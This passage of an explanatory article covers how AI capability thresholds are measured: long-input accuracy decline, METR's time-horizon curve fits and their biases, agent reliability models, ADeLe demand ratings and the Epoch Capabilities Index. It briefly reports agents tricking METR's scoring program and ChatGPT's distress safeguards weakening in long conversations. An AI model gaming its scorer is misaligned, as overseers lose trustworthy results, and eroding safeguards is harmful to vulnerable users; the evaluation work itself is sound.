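| Unchanged | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| STRING | 38.0 | 34.4 | 33.1 | 26.7 |
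| The paper's own method | 56.5 | 54.9 | 43.8 | 29.1 |

STRING replaces position numbers that were rare in training with ones that were common. It barely changes the score at 4K but recovers about half of the loss at 32K, which suggests that part of the decline comes from too little training on long distances between tokens. The paper's own method raises scores at every length, but the model still loses about half of its 4K score by 32K, so the method doesn't make it much less sensitive to length.

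If models fail on long inputs partly because they saw too few long texts in training, developers could train them on longer ones. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that this helps only up to a point. Performance levelled off or began to fall once the training window was roughly 15 to 32 times as long as the average test text. The finding mostly shows that very long training windows can harm performance on shorter texts, and is much weaker evidence about how such a model would handle a text that fills its window.

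### Does more reasoning help?

Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often set how much. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this setting with CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks that depend on unfamiliar material, such as the laws of an invented country. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% of the tasks at low reasoning effort and 23.7% at high effort. At both settings, it solved a smaller share of the tasks as the input got longer.

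It is unclear how much of that decline is due to length, because the tasks with the longest inputs on average were also the hardest. These tasks, which ask models to discover laws in data or to work within simulations, had an average input of 16.7K tokens and an average success rate of 11.8%. Dou and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 lost more than 20 points between inputs under 15K tokens and inputs over 120K, but their summary of the tasks gives a maximum length of 65K, so the length at which the drop occurs is uncertain.

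The scoring is also all-or-nothing, and tasks average 16.6 requirements each, so answers that are mostly right could still produce the low totals.

Yen and colleagues similarly found that raising the reasoning allowance from 8K to 16K tokens helped on some tasks, but a further increase to 32K generally didn't. Some Qwen models tried to write out every swap in the cup game and ran out of tokens before answering.

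A model that runs out of room for its answer can fail a test even if it used the input correctly. In an extreme case from Verma, Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on school mathematics problems when its answers were limited to eight tokens and 93.18% when the limit was 1,024. If longer inputs lead to longer reasoning, a fixed output limit can produce a drop in scores that looks just like a failure to use the input. Testers can check for this by reporting how many answers hit the limit at each input length.

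### Reading only what is needed

Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) argue in *You don't need long context* that a model needn't read a long input from start to finish to answer a question about it. They stored each input as files and gave the model commands for searching and reading parts of them. If the working text approached a set limit, the model summarised its progress and started afresh from the summary.

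On seven sets of long-input tasks, GPT 5.6 Sol scored between 1.0 and 30.9 points higher this way than when it received the whole input at once. For Claude Opus 4.5, the change ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 40.0. But Opus accepts only 200K tokens, and some of the inputs were far longer, including RULER tasks at 256K and 500K, so its full-input score on those tasks couldn't reflect the whole text. GPT 5.6 Sol accepts about a million tokens, so most of its comparisons are fairer.

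Belcak and colleagues conclude that long contexts are unnecessary for such work, but accept that some tasks may still benefit from them. They give the example of an agent that watches a long series of coin tosses and later has to name one of the results. A short summary can't hold every result, so they propose keeping the full record in a file where the agent can look it up.

A model and a system built around it can therefore have very different thresholds. To test how a product handles long documents, a tester should let it search as it would in use and vary the document size. The drop-off may then come from the search. For example, a search for "Dresden" would not find NoLiMa's sentence about the opera house, so the model would have to search for the city's landmarks instead. The model's effective length still matters because it determines how much text the system can safely give it at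 a time.

### When the weakening behaviour is a safeguard

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that all 26 models tested at both 32K and 128K tokens were less accurate at 128K, with a median loss of 10.4 percentage points. Most also invented answers more often at 128K when asked about things that weren't in the documents. The rate of invented answers rose from 3.4% to 12.4% for GLM 4.5 Air and from 41.7% to 53.9% for Llama 3.3 70B.

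Models can also fail in long conversations, where the consequences may be more serious. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress can become less reliable as a conversation grows. The model might direct someone to a helpline at first, but many messages later give a reply that its safety training should have prevented.

OpenAI published no success rates by conversation length with that statement, so the statement gives no threshold. As a conversation gets longer, the user may also press harder or the subject may shift. To measure the effect of length, a tester could end conversations of different lengths with the same message, using small talk before it in one set and discussion of the message's subject in the other. If the safeguard weakened only in the second set, the cause would more likely be the conversation's content than its length.

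## Where do AI agents fail as tasks get longer?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It runs a command or opens a file, reads the result and chooses the next action, sometimes for hours. A longer task gives it more chances to make a mistake that ruins the final result.

### The same risk at every step

Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step makes the whole task fail. If the steps are independent, the success rate is pⁿ. With p = 0.999, it falls to 80% after

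n = ln 0.8 / ln 0.999 ≈ 223 steps,

and to 50% after about 693. After twice as many steps, it is 25%.

The philosopher Toby Ord applied this model to METR's software tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Ord measured length by the minutes a person would need, not by steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes, its success rate halves whenever the task grows by a fixed amount, which Ord called the agent's half-life. The half-life is also the 50% time horizon, and every other threshold follows from it. For a half-life of 12 hours, the thresholds are:

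| Required success rate | 50% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task | 12 h | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min | 10 min |

Ord found that the model fitted METR's data well, and suggested that longer tasks contain more subtasks, where failing any one means failing the whole task. If that is right, small gains in reliability would let agents complete much longer tasks. Halving the risk per step doubles the half-life. An agent that notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors would increase its half-life from 693 steps to about 6,930, provided that the repairs don't cause new errors.

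The risk of failure may not be constant, though. It could rise as work accumulates, or fall once the agent has finished the difficult part.

### A cliff on repetitive work

*How Focused Are LLMs?* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the risk rises. The researchers gave five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tasks that repeat one simple operation. In the simplest task, the model replaces every letter in a string with the next letter of a short alphabet, so that with the letters A to D, ADBAA becomes BACBB. The other tasks were adding long numbers and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The models could not run code, and an answer counted only if it was entirely correct.

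Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on short strings and then dropped quickly toward zero, typically at a length somewhere between 10 and 100. Hou and colleagues fitted the curve

success rate = exp(−β₀ αᴺ⁻¹ N),

where N is the length of the string, β₀ is the error rate for a single operation, and α is the factor by which the error rate grows with each added letter. If α is 1, the risk is constant. The table compares a constant risk with a cliff, using invented values of β₀ = 0.0001 and α = 1.05 for the cliff:

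| Letters in the string | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 79% | 63% | 50% | 40% | 31% |
| Cliff | 99% | 90% | 50% | 2% | 0% |

Both curves have a 50% threshold of 90 letters, but the 80% threshold is 29 letters for the constant risk and 71 for the cliff. Splitting 90 letters into three strings of 30 leaves the chance of a perfect result at 50% with the constant risk but raises it to 96% with the cliff, less any loss from errors the model makes in dividing and rejoining the string.

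Hou and colleagues suspect that errors interfere with one another through the model's attention mechanism. They derived the same formula from a physical model of interacting magnets. But the formula only requires the error rate to depend on total length, so it would fit equally well if a longer string made every letter harder and no error caused another. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by measuring accuracy at each position. If errors spread from earlier letters to later ones, the model should get the first ten letters of a long string right as often as those of a short one.

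This is good evidence that the risk isn't always constant, but weak evidence about agents. An agent writing software can run its program and fix it if it fails, and it could do the letter task with a one-line script. METR also wouldn't count a string of identical operations as a long task. It treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. A typical long task in its suite is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem.

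### How METR times its tasks

METR pays skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to attempt its software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task typically gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and its human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the human time is √(1 × 4), or two hours. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable times and used an expert's estimate.

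These times are for people new to the project. METR compares these people to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and expects that someone who already knew the code would be faster. The times also measure only how hard a task is, not how long an agent works on it. When an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person.

Each agent attempts each task about six to eight times. METR's staff check the runs for cases where the agent tricked the scoring program, and correct those scores by hand.

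### From success rates to a horizon

METR then fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures, with the human time t on a log scale:

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−b(ln h − ln t)]).

Here h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. The curve is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)ᵇ.

At t = h the odds are even. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is

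h × (1/4)^(1/b).

When h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours for a slope of 1 and about 1.2 hours for a slope of 0.6. Two agents with the same h can therefore differ by a factor of 2.5 in the length of task they complete 80% of the time.

In March 2026, METR's fit gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6. The 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon. It would be about a third under Ord's constant-risk model and four-fifths under the invented cliff. Success on these tasks therefore declines even more gradually than Ord's model predicts.

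One possible reason for the gradual decline is that the suite mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 100 hours on the rest. Its risk of failure is constant over time on each kind, but its 80% horizon over the whole suite would be only 15% of its 50% horizon. Part of the decline may also come from how METR fits the curve.

### Better on easy tasks, shorter horizon

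In its March 2026 sensitivity analysis, METR counted every Opus 4.6 attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to just over 2 hours.

The cause is the same weakness that Wichmann and Hill found in curves without a lapse rate. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that take a person a minute or two, and those failures flatten the whole curve. Once the failures are gone, the curve can follow the longer tasks more closely. These are approximate predictions from the two fits, taking slopes of 0.6 and 0.95:

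| Human time | 1 min | 15 min | 2 h | 12 h | 24 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data, 12 h horizon | 98% | 91% | 75% | 50% | 40% |
| Altered data, 9 h horizon | 99.7% | 97% | 81% | 43% | 28% |

The curves cross at about five and a half hours. The altered data give higher predictions for shorter tasks and lower ones for longer tasks, although the agent's performance on long tasks has not changed. The change substantially affected the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, whose horizon was closest to the end of the suite. The suite had no tasks above 30 hours, so there was little data to constrain the right-hand side of that model's curve.

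METR tried about a dozen ways to address the problem. One capped the success rate at 99.5%. Others used curves that allow more failures on easy tasks, or minimised squared errors, which penalises confident wrong predictions less severely. The reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%, compared with the standard fit. One of them, the Weibull curve, generalises Ord's model by letting the risk of failure rise or fall as the task goes on. It predicted results on unseen families of tasks about as well as the standard logistic curve.

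Giving every model the same slope produced the best predictions, apparently because estimating a separate slope for each one added more noise than information. This is a reason not to read much into small differences between models' 80% horizons.

METR had also found a mistake in its analysis. Until March, its program penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 already includes the correction.

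The choice of tasks mattered at least as much. About 15% of the suite is public, so a developer could have trained on it, deliberately or not. When METR left those tasks out, most 50% horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from leaving out RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR's explanation is that Opus 4.6 is good at this kind of work and that a handful of tasks can move a horizon by hours.

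### How long do the tasks really take?

METR can only roughly estimate how long each task takes a person. According to its own analysis, 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four.

These errors bias the horizon estimates rather than simply cancelling out. The tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, because an upward error can put a task among the longest. An agent that completes a "20-hour" task that really takes 10 hours gets too much credit, which pushes the 50% horizon up for the most capable agents. The 80% horizon tends to be too low, because it is sensitive to hard tasks that METR has recorded as short.

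METR couldn't remove the errors in its task times, so it estimated their effect by adding known amounts of noise, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating the trend back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this put the 50% horizon at 7 hours 38 minutes, and at 5 hours 20 minutes on the private tasks alone. METR puts little weight on the exact figures. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain increased the horizon by anywhere from 0 to 150%. A cruder check, which capped every task at eight hours, reduced recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

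In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in late November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found a bias in the other direction. METR leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 4.5 hours and a third gives up after 8. The human time is then 3 hours, although the third person would have needed at least 8. Counting that attempt as 8 hours would raise the figure to 4.2. In the real data, accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

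Random uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. A systematic error would have a much larger effect. If METR's testers were all faster or slower than typical experts by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. An estimated 12-hour horizon could then really be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

The trend is much more robust. The doubling time, which is how long the best models' horizons take to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor multiplies all the horizons too, which doesn't change the doubling time, but an error that differs between short and long tasks could change it. ErnestScribbler, who asked METR for the data to check, points out that METR may have had stronger professionals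 attempt the harder tasks. If so, the recorded times for the long tasks are too short, and horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows.

### Is a tenfold increase always the same size?

Time horizons also assume a stable relationship between how long a task takes a human and how hard it is for an AI. In Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. A system that goes from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

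METR had also tried flexible curves, but they did no better than its simpler fit. METR fitted a separate curve to each system, while Nguyen and Fithian used results from all 26 systems to estimate the shape of one shared conversion from the time a task takes humans to its difficulty.

They then plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, the plot was almost identical to METR's original chart. So METR's chart seems to be a good record of how ability on these tasks has grown, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. The flat stretch is mainly a problem for comparisons with older systems such as GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes, because horizons of many hours lie well outside it.

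The method may not suit other kinds of task at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time was a poor predictor of AI success on questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks. If longer tasks aren't reliably harder for the agent, an evaluator can still fit a curve and estimate a horizon, but users can learn very little from it. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the relationship between human time and AI success could flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours.

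### The November 2026 update

By 2026, the best models were becoming too capable for the suite to measure well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a January forecast that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, didn't take the number literally, because the suite has few long tasks and many of their human times are guesses. The 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, includes every alternative estimate for Opus 4.6 given above.

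*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, presents METR's results from a new suite that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is around the top of Cotra's forecast range, although the forecast was for the old suite.

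The doubling time has shortened as well. For models released since 2023, METR (2026) put it at 165 days on its original suite and 131 days on the version it introduced in January. Some of the drop from 165 to 131 days reflects the choice of tasks and models, since METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Faisal gives the latest figure as 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Horizons grow nearly fivefold in a year at a doubling time of 165 days and about tenfold at 110 days.

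The working-week figure is less certain than the trend because most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. Few of the longest tasks have measured times, so it is hard to check whether difficulty keeps rising with human time as it does over most of the old range.

Agents did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and had its own researchers assess the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that none of the designs was useful to METR. Yet METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below" for models from a year earlier. These findings are consistent if a design can pass METR's bar without being good enough to use. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

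Ratings like these don't give a time horizon, and the suite contains only a few such tasks. But the ratings do show that the working-week horizon applies to work that a program can check. Developers can train models on such work by automatically rewarding correct results, which is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether a result is good.

### Horizons at work

Companies have begun to measure their agents on real assignments, and the resulting time horizons are far shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents speed up the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That would put their 50% horizon at roughly two or three hours. Success also depends on the kind of work, as the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but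 failed 75% of complex coding tasks about running models efficiently.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from real work with forecasts based on METR's chart. According to Faisal's summary, agents' 80% horizons on real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The forecasts were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam attributes the gap to how benchmark tasks are chosen. Tasks that a program can score are likely to be tidier than everyday work.

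Independent evidence supports this explanation. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their success rates dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

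The factors of 33 and 41 are much less reliable than the direction of the gap. Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models and estimated their horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The units may differ too. If a company counts the hours of employees who know its code, a two-hour task there might take METR's outside contractors a day.

Naam also discusses the objection that some real assignments are impossible, perhaps because the agent lacks a password or the request contains a mistake. Such tasks lower the 80% horizon proportionally far more than the 50% horizon. For example, an agent might have a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6. If 15% of its assignments are impossible at any length, its 50% horizon falls to 6.6 hours. To succeed 80% of the time overall, it must complete 94% of the possible tasks, so its 80% horizon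 falls from 1.2 hours to 7 minutes. A company that wants to know whether its agents struggle with long tasks should count the impossible assignments separately, but the 7-minute figure is the right one for a manager who hands over work without knowing which assignments are possible.

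## Can one map cover many conditions at once?

A tester who finds one threshold for document length and another for the number of reasoning steps still doesn't know what happens when a long document comes with a many-step question. Suppose Model D, another invented language model, has to combine one, two, four or eight facts from a document to answer each question:

| Correct out of 100 | 4K | 16K | 64K | 128K |
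|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 99 | 98 | 96 | 94 |
| Two facts | 98 | 96 | 92 | 88 |
| Four facts | 96 | 92 | 85 | 78 |
| Eight facts | 92 | 85 | 72 | 61 |

The criterion is 90 right answers. Model D meets it on one-fact questions at every length tested up to 128K tokens, and in 4K documents at every number of facts tested up to eight. A tester who ran only one of these two series would therefore find no drop-off. Together, the two series cover seven of the 16 combinations, and Model D fails six of the other nine. The boundary between passing and failing runs diagonally across the table, so the longest document Model D can handle depends on how many facts the question requires.

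Each score is the model's accuracy on a single fact raised to the power of the number of facts, because one misread fact makes the answer wrong. Model D reads each fact correctly 99% of the time at 4K, 98% at 16K, 96% at 64K and 94% at 128K. Between 4K and 128K, its success rate therefore falls from 99% to 94% on questions that need one fact, and from 92% (0.99⁸) to 61% (0.94⁸) on questions that need eight.

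Without knowing that rule, a tester couldn't work out the score of 61 from the two single-axis tests. Length alone leaves 94/99 of the best score, and eight facts alone leave 92/99. Multiplying the best score by both fractions predicts 87 right answers. Adding the two losses in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) predicts about 65. So whether two axes "interact" depends partly on how we expect their separate losses to combine.

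Qwen3-8B, the small open model in Verma's tests, failed in much the same way. It could handle a long text or a six-step chain, but usually not both at once.

With two axes, a tester can measure a threshold on one at several settings of the other, as vision scientists do when they find the lowest visible contrast for each fineness of pattern. Adding more axes soon requires too many probes to be practical. At six levels per axis and 100 probes per combination, two axes take 3,600 probes, four take 129,600 and six take about 4.7 million.

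### ADeLe's 18 rubrics

Testers can avoid building a grid by rating existing questions on many axes. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) did this for 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, using a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2026. Each question had 19 ratings with six levels each, so a full grid would have needed 6¹⁹ questions, or about 600 trillion, to put one in every cell.

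Eighteen of the ratings measure demands. Eleven concern abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five concern fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely it is that the question has appeared before, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need. Volume is included because a question with ten easy sums, all of which must be right, is harder than a question with one but doesn't require better arithmetic. The nineteenth rating, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

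Each demand has a rubric that describes levels from 0 to 5+, with three example questions for each level. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look may be level 4 for understanding minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated every question on all 18 scales, which made 289,944 ratings. To check them, five people rated a small sample and then agreed on a level for each item by the Delphi method, in which raters revise their answers after seeing the group's. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with the index

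r = 1 − (variance between raters / variance expected from random ratings),

where 1 is perfect and researchers usually accept anything above 0.7. The five people averaged 0.83 with one another, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 with their consensus. If random ratings would be spread evenly over the six levels, 0.86 corresponds to a typical disagreement of about nine-tenths of a level. GPT-4o therefore agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another, but a single rating could easily be one level off.

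### From ratings to an ability score

After a model answers all the questions, the researchers plot its success rate against demand level for each of the 18 scales. But most questions demand several things at once. If a question needs level 2 logic and level 5 chemistry, a failure on it is weak evidence about the model's logic.

Zhou and colleagues keep a question at level 2 of the logic curve, for example, only if none of its other demands exceeds 2. Very few questions demand only one ability, so a stricter rule would have discarded nearly everything. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, their rule left 3,785 questions for the natural-science curve.

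They then fit a falling logistic curve to the success rates. Every level counts equally in the fit, except that levels with fewer than 100 questions count for less. The ability score is roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50%, so it is a threshold in the psychophysical sense. Llama-3.1-405B scores 4.3 for natural science and got 62% of those questions right overall. Adding hundreds of copies of each level 5 question would lower that average to below 40%, but the ability score would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level wouldn't change.

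Strictly, the score is the area under the fitted curve from level 0 upward. The two definitions agree when the curve starts near 100%, but the curves of weak models often start far lower. Take the curve

p = 1 / (1 + exp[0.5(x − 1)]),

which starts at 62% and crosses 50% at level 1. The area under it is 1.9, so this model would get nearly twice the score that the 50% definition implies.

High ability scores also need care, because an ability of 6 or 7 is an extrapolation. The scales stop at 5+, and the strongest models still answer many level 5 questions correctly, so their curves may cross 50% beyond the last tested level. To make the curves fall, Zhou and colleagues add an imaginary level 20 at which every model scores zero, and give that point half of the total weight in the fit.

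The 15 models tested were OpenAI models, Meta's Llama models and small models trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size. Models that write out their reasoning did better at logic and mathematics, picking out relevant information, and understanding minds, although only about 300 questions tested understanding minds.

### Does the profile predict new answers?

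A set of 18 ability scores is useful as a map only if it predicts which new questions the model will get right. Suppose a model has scores of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model falls two levels short on the second ability, so we would expect it to fail. To estimate the probability of a correct answer, Zhou and colleagues apply a standard logistic function to each gap between ability and demand, which here gives 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. They then average these four values together with the chance of guessing right.

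Choosing an average means assuming something about how abilities combine. Leaving out the guessing term, the ordinary mean of those four numbers is 67%, which lets the three strong abilities make up for the weak one. The geometric mean (the fourth root of their product) is 52%, and the smallest number is 12%. Some abilities can compensate for one another, as when a person recognises a friend by voice instead of by face, but skill at logic can't replace a missing fact about chemistry. On the real data, a compromise between the ordinary and geometric means ranked questions best.

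Zhou and colleagues got better predictions by letting a program learn the combination. For each model, they trained a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, on each question's 19 ratings and whether the model answered it correctly. The forest doesn't use the ability scores. They compared it with two predictors that use the question's text, one based on standard numerical representations of its words and the other a Llama model fine-tuned for this task.

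The measure is AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate of the 15 models:

| New questions from | Demand ratings | Word representations | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks used in training | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
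| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings rank questions no better than the fine-tuned model does, but they do better on unfamiliar ones. On new benchmarks, the word-based predictor does slightly worse than guessing. The probabilities from the ratings are also closer to the actual success rates, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model.

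For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model tested, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, a sharp drop that isn't visible in the averages. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this drop to a shortage of very hard questions and of varied combinations of demands. If they are right, the method would be even weaker for today's models unless someone adds harder questions.

Microsoft's summary of the study, *ADeLe*, reports "approximately 88% accuracy" in predicting how models like GPT-4o perform on unfamiliar tasks. The matching figure in the paper appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is for familiar tasks and isn't a share of correct predictions. On new benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.83. Accuracy would be a poor measure because predicting that o1 would get every question right would have been correct 84% of the time.

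Most of the predictive accuracy is available without the 18 scales. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5, with no rubric. On new benchmarks, a predictor using only that rating reached an AUROC of 0.70, against 0.75 for the full set of scales, which is about four-fifths of the full set's improvement over guessing. The full set adds a modest amount of accuracy and also gives a reason for the expected failure, which a single rating can't.

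Comparing the forest with a simpler predictor also gives a rough idea of how much interactions matter. Logistic regression adds up the weighted demands in log-odds, so it treats each demand's effect as the same whatever the others are. It averaged 0.80 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks, about 0.04 below the forest both times. Interactions can't account for all of that gap, because the forest can also fit curved effects. Adding up separate effects therefore works fairly well for these questions, but most of them are short exam-style items. Many-step questions about long documents could behave more like Model D's table.

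### Difficulty inferred from the answers

ADeLe fixes each question's difficulty before any model answers it. Item response theory, which the adaptive tests described earlier use to choose questions, works out difficulty from the answers. Its two-parameter formula, as before, is

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)]),

with ability θ, difficulty b and discrimination a.

For one model, θ is fixed, and the formula describes a response curve over questions of increasing difficulty. Success falls through 50% where b equals θ, and a determines how steeply. This is the psychometric function with a logistic curve for F, a reversed axis, and guess and lapse rates of zero. A three-parameter version adds a guess rate:

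p = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)]).

Some versions also allow for inattention, which does the work of a lapse rate.

Hearing tests and item response theory use matching formulas, but in a hearing test the tester sets the loudness and estimates only the listener's curve. In item response theory, a question's difficulty, b, isn't known in advance, so the researcher estimates the difficulties and abilities together from a table of which models solved which questions. A question that only strong models solve gets a high b.

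This freedom usually gives a close fit, because each question can take whatever difficulty best explains the answers. But the units have no meaning outside the table. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − b unchanged, and doubling them all while halving every a leaves a(θ − b) unchanged. All these versions fit the data equally well, so the researcher has to pick one. The estimates can also shift when new models join the table, and a question that no model has attempted has no difficulty estimate. With ADeLe, a researcher can rate a new question straight away, and one model's scores don't depend on which others took the test.

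### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same formula to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 38 benchmarks and 179 models, using 1,324 scores that covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The method links an easy benchmark to a hard one through models tested on both. Their scores show how far apart the two benchmarks are in difficulty, so models tested on only one can be placed on the same scale. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now uses 41 benchmarks.

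Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 points. To go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%, a model needs about 35 more points on WeirdML, whose slope is 0.08, and about 13 more on ARC-AGI, whose slope is 0.21. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty more sharply than WeirdML does, but over a narrower range.

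The index's units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes absolute values as "meaningless by themselves". A user can't tell from a score of 145 which tasks a model can do, but can get a rough idea from a time horizon of two hours. Nguyen and Fithian explain that the index can combine so many benchmarks because its scale has no meaning outside the index. METR's scale requires human completion times for every task, whereas the index uses only benchmark scores.

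Relating capability scores to another measure can restore some of their meaning. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from their scores to the logarithm of METR's time horizons, and it explained 85% of the variation among held-out models. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. But this conversion describes how the two measures have moved together in past models. A developer who improved a model only at mathematics could raise its index score without enabling it to finish longer software tasks.

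The index also compresses every ability into one number, which Ho and colleagues call a simplification. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The choice of benchmarks also affects the index, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

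Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for different domains, as described in *Domain-specific ECI*. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities. It then rescales each domain so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is again at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which means each of these two models has the same score in every domain by construction. The scores can be used to compare models within a domain such as mathematics, but a model with 145 in mathematics and 140 in coding isn't necessarily better at mathematics than at coding.

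### Are the scales sound?

Equal steps on a rubric may not be equal steps in difficulty. Zhou and colleagues designed each level to be about ten times as demanding as the one before. Roughly, a group of 100 people should almost certainly include someone who can answer a level 2 question, while a level 3 question takes a group of 1,000. But GPT-4o assigns levels by comparing questions with written descriptions, not by counting the people who can answer them, so the actual spacing may be uneven. A rise from level 3 to level 4 could then be a bigger improvement than a rise from level 4 to level 5.

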